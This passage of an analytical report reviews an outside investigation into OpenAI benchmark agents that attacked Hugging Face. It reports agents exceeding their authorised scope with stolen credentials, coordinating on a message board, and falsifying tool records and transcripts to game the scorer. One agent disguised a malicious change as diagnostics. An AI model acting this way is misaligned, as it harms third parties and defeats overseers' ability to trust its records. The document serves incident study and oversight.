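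| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, talks with nine OpenAI researchers | How the agents cooperated and what reasons they wrote down | Training records, the response to the earlier warnings, events after 13 July |

The entries on what Hugging Face and OpenAI lacked are inferences from what each company controlled. Hugging Face published its own account on 29 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that it included lines of code and evidence from the company's systems and was more technical than OpenAI's, which was almost entirely prose.

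OpenAI and the outside investigators give times for the credentials, the disclosed data and the first command that differ by less than ten minutes. But OpenAI reports that the agent found 14 valid credentials on the morning of 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues describe two. The agent may have tested two before it found the others, but neither report mentions the difference. The agreement on times is weaker evidence than it looks, because the investigators took some technical details of the attack from the companies' timelines.

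### A sample chosen for signs of intrusion

The investigators originally had two days on site, starting on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. At first they worked with about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. OpenAI added about 200 transcripts during that visit and supplied the full copy of the board late on the last day.

OpenAI had found these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Such a search is useful for learning how an attack worked, but its results are poor evidence of how typical the attackers were, because agents that worked on other projects or decided not to take part are less likely to appear in them.

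During the second visit, the investigators tested how much they were missing. They took a random sample of messages from the board, picked out the 15 about the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the writers of only three, and OpenAI found six when it searched again. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for writers the search had missed. The investigators had already drafted two versions of their report based on less than a third of the relevant activity, though both warned OpenAI that the evidence might be incomplete.

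For the third visit OpenAI used a simpler search, which picked out every ExploitGym transcript from the right dates that mentioned the message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They took a fresh sample of 100 messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
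| Found neither | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is slightly too confident, because one failure in a sample of 100 is also compatible with a true figure of about 95%. They estimate that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts ended early, and others had gaps because restarting the agent's computing environment had erased its recent activity.

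This test is worth copying. It requires two records of the same events, made by different software, so that a reader can draw a sample from one and look for it in the other. An investigator who receives only a set of transcripts cannot run it.

### Working out the time of each action

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run, but no timestamps for the actions within it. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, the investigators could not tell which agent had an idea first or which message had prompted an action.

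They solved most of the problem by looking for moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for instance because it had asked its computer for the date. Suppose an agent saw the time t₁ at entry k₁ of its transcript and the time t₂ at entry k₂. The estimated time of an entry k between them is

t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

In an invented example, if the agent saw 12:00 at entry 40 and 12:30 at entry 60, the formula puts entry 50 at 12:15. The formula assumes that every step between entries took the same time. If the step from entry 40 to entry 41 was a command that ran for 20 minutes, and the remaining steps took equal time, entry 50 came at about 12:25.

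The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the neighbouring ones. In about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Most of the tests came from stretches where the method works best, because agents tended to see the clock several times in quick succession.

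An error of that size can make an effect appear to come before its cause. One transcript seemed to show an agent tampering with its records before the message board existed, even though the agents developed these methods largely by sharing them there. The investigators now think that the estimated time was wrong, that the entries were out of order, or that the event was not tampering. An ordinary timestamp on each entry would have ruled out at least the first explanation.

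### A coordinator mistaken for a project phase

The word PHASEONE, which appeared often in the messages and in the agents' reasoning, was a name taken from the program an agent had to attack. Wijk and colleagues at first thought it was a stage in one of the agents' large projects, and learned what it was on their third visit. The agent that started the message board had called itself PHASEONE10841. A second agent with the same task adopted a similar name, received the first one's notes and took over much of its work.

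Attributing the messages correctly changed the investigators' picture of how the agents were organised. The second agent had sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. After their second visit, the investigators had still been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. They could judge this much better once they could trace nearly every message to the agent that wrote it.

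The messages were all accurate and available, so better storage could not have prevented this misreading. A reader who mistakes a coordinator for a project phase will probably also underestimate how much the group depended on one agent, and might overlook the obvious precaution of stopping that agent first.

### Were the agents after the answers or the scorer?

OpenAI's report explains the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding or stealing solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, so stealing answers would have gained them little.

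The agents did not submit the flags, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They got this idea from the academic paper on ExploitGym. So they looked for ways to make their work appear legitimate, and searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scoring worked.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could learn, OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flag. Someone who knew how OpenAI marked the test but had only a list of the agents' actions would have struggled to explain why agents that already had the answers kept looking. The explanation depends on their false belief about the scorer, which appears in their reasoning texts and messages.

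The investigators had a model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. An agent could have several:

| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or transcripts of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or shared infrastructure in general | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
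| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60 of the agents as motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they point out that the two motives overlap, because a transcript of someone else's attempt might reveal both how the scorer works and how to solve the task. The evidence favours the investigators' explanation but does not show that OpenAI's is entirely wrong.

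The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. If the agents were looking for answers, storing the answers out of their reach would help, but it would have done little to stop agents that could already calculate every flag.

OpenAI could help settle the question by repeating the benchmark in a properly sealed environment and telling half of the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents submitted their calculated flags and stopped, while the others kept searching, the investigators' explanation would look much stronger. But the investigators could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. Containing a dangerous model is reasonable, and the test remains possible in principle because the company kept a copy.

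The reasoning texts left less doubt about whether the agents had misunderstood their instructions. In the shutdown experiments described earlier, unclear instructions explained much of the models' resistance. Here, the agents were told to use only the specified flaw, and they often acknowledged that they were going beyond this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators searched between 10 and 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task.

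One agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was malicious and did not take part. Another stopped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this would deceive a real person. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents had considered alerting a human, but none had done so.

The test's design also contributed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve with the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. The two figures seem to conflict, because if the creators' estimate is right, at least 30% of the tasks should have gone unsolved. One possible reason is that OpenAI's marking did not check the method, so a model could have received credit for an impossible task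 by reaching the flag some other way.

### Errors of the models that read the logs

Many of the transcripts contained several million tokens. If the average was two million, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 62 years to finish all 1,300. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Running these agents used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

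These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had to accept much of it without checking. They caught several mistakes:

- An analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- An early search for deception failed to find any falsified tool records. A later search designed for the purpose found many, but still missed some.
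- The model that sorted messages by project could not reliably distinguish plans to alter transcripts from plans to trick the scorer, so the investigators merged the two groups.

In the most revealing mistake, an analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that an attacking agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had described the change as harmless diagnostics. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the write-up, it suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the attacker had obtained approval on the message board, although that approval had come from other agents taking part in the attack.

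Wijk and colleagues say that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. Its error here differs from those that failure-attribution benchmarks measure, because the model found the right event and described the action but misjudged what it amounted to. The second opinion did not help because it came from the same model. A model from another developer might not have shared this tendency, and a person who read the original entry should have seen the problem quickly.

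GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to protect the agents in the transcripts, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. They still think using it was justified, because people could not have done the work in the time available. Using a model that had not taken part would have removed one reason for suspicion, but it might have required OpenAI to share confidential transcripts with a competitor.

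Some results depended heavily on how the investigators worded the question. They report that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer.

### Altered and missing records

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool records. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.

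OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, in which none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. But Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI gave them transcripts in which agents had altered outputs. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they do. Wijk and colleagues could not raise the discrepancy in their report because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

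OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then, agents had regained administrator access to the server, which might have allowed them to change or delete old messages. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely, since the agents had little reason to do it and had failed in the attempts the researchers could see. But the researchers had no transcripts from those last days, so they could not check.

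The investigators also do not know why so many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all 11 that a model had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The agents had not mentioned that their time was running out, so the investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The coordinators stopped a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, and nobody has explained whether this happened by luck, because of a technical limit or because someone decided to stop them.

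### Who set the terms of the investigation

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested about whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded attacks on other targets and three parts of METR's general proposal for such inquiries: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents, how it arose in training and could be addressed, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

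Because of these limits, the investigators could not check the part of the story that is most embarrassing for OpenAI. The warnings in May came before the period under review. The alert of 27 June fell within that period, but OpenAI's handling of it was out of scope, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in those weeks and why they let the tests continue. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing facts that reflect badly on it, but outsiders cannot tell whether it left any out.

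OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish 30 verbatim, and they paraphrased some of the others. They mark each paraphrase and show where they were unsure of the meaning, which is good practice. Readers still have to trust the investigators' interpretation of often cryptic text.

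Outsiders also cannot read the exact prompt. Forlini notes that OpenAI left it out of its report and did not answer when asked whether it had modified the benchmark's standard wording. The investigators only summarise the instructions. Their summary and the agents' remarks suggest that the rules were clear, but small changes in wording had large effects in the shutdown experiments, so the full text would be useful.

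Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement. They took no payment apart from the free credits, and they state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI answered their questions, gave them transcripts with the original reasoning, and supplied more data when Wijk and colleagues showed that the first set was incomplete. They also argue that it is valuable for a company to bring in outsiders while it is still investigating, and that harsh treatment could discourage other companies from doing so.

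The statement about redactions is a safeguard because the investigators could have used it to say that OpenAI had suppressed something important, but it does not cover matters they were never allowed to examine. They also admit that wanting companies to stay willing to cooperate affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. This admission is unusually candid, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

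Their work was still more independent than the review that Cruise commissioned from its own law firm, and they publicly corrected OpenAI's explanation of the motive. But their independence was limited because OpenAI could have refused them access. Air accident investigators have a legal right of access, so they don't have to consider whether a critical report will keep them from investigating the next crash.
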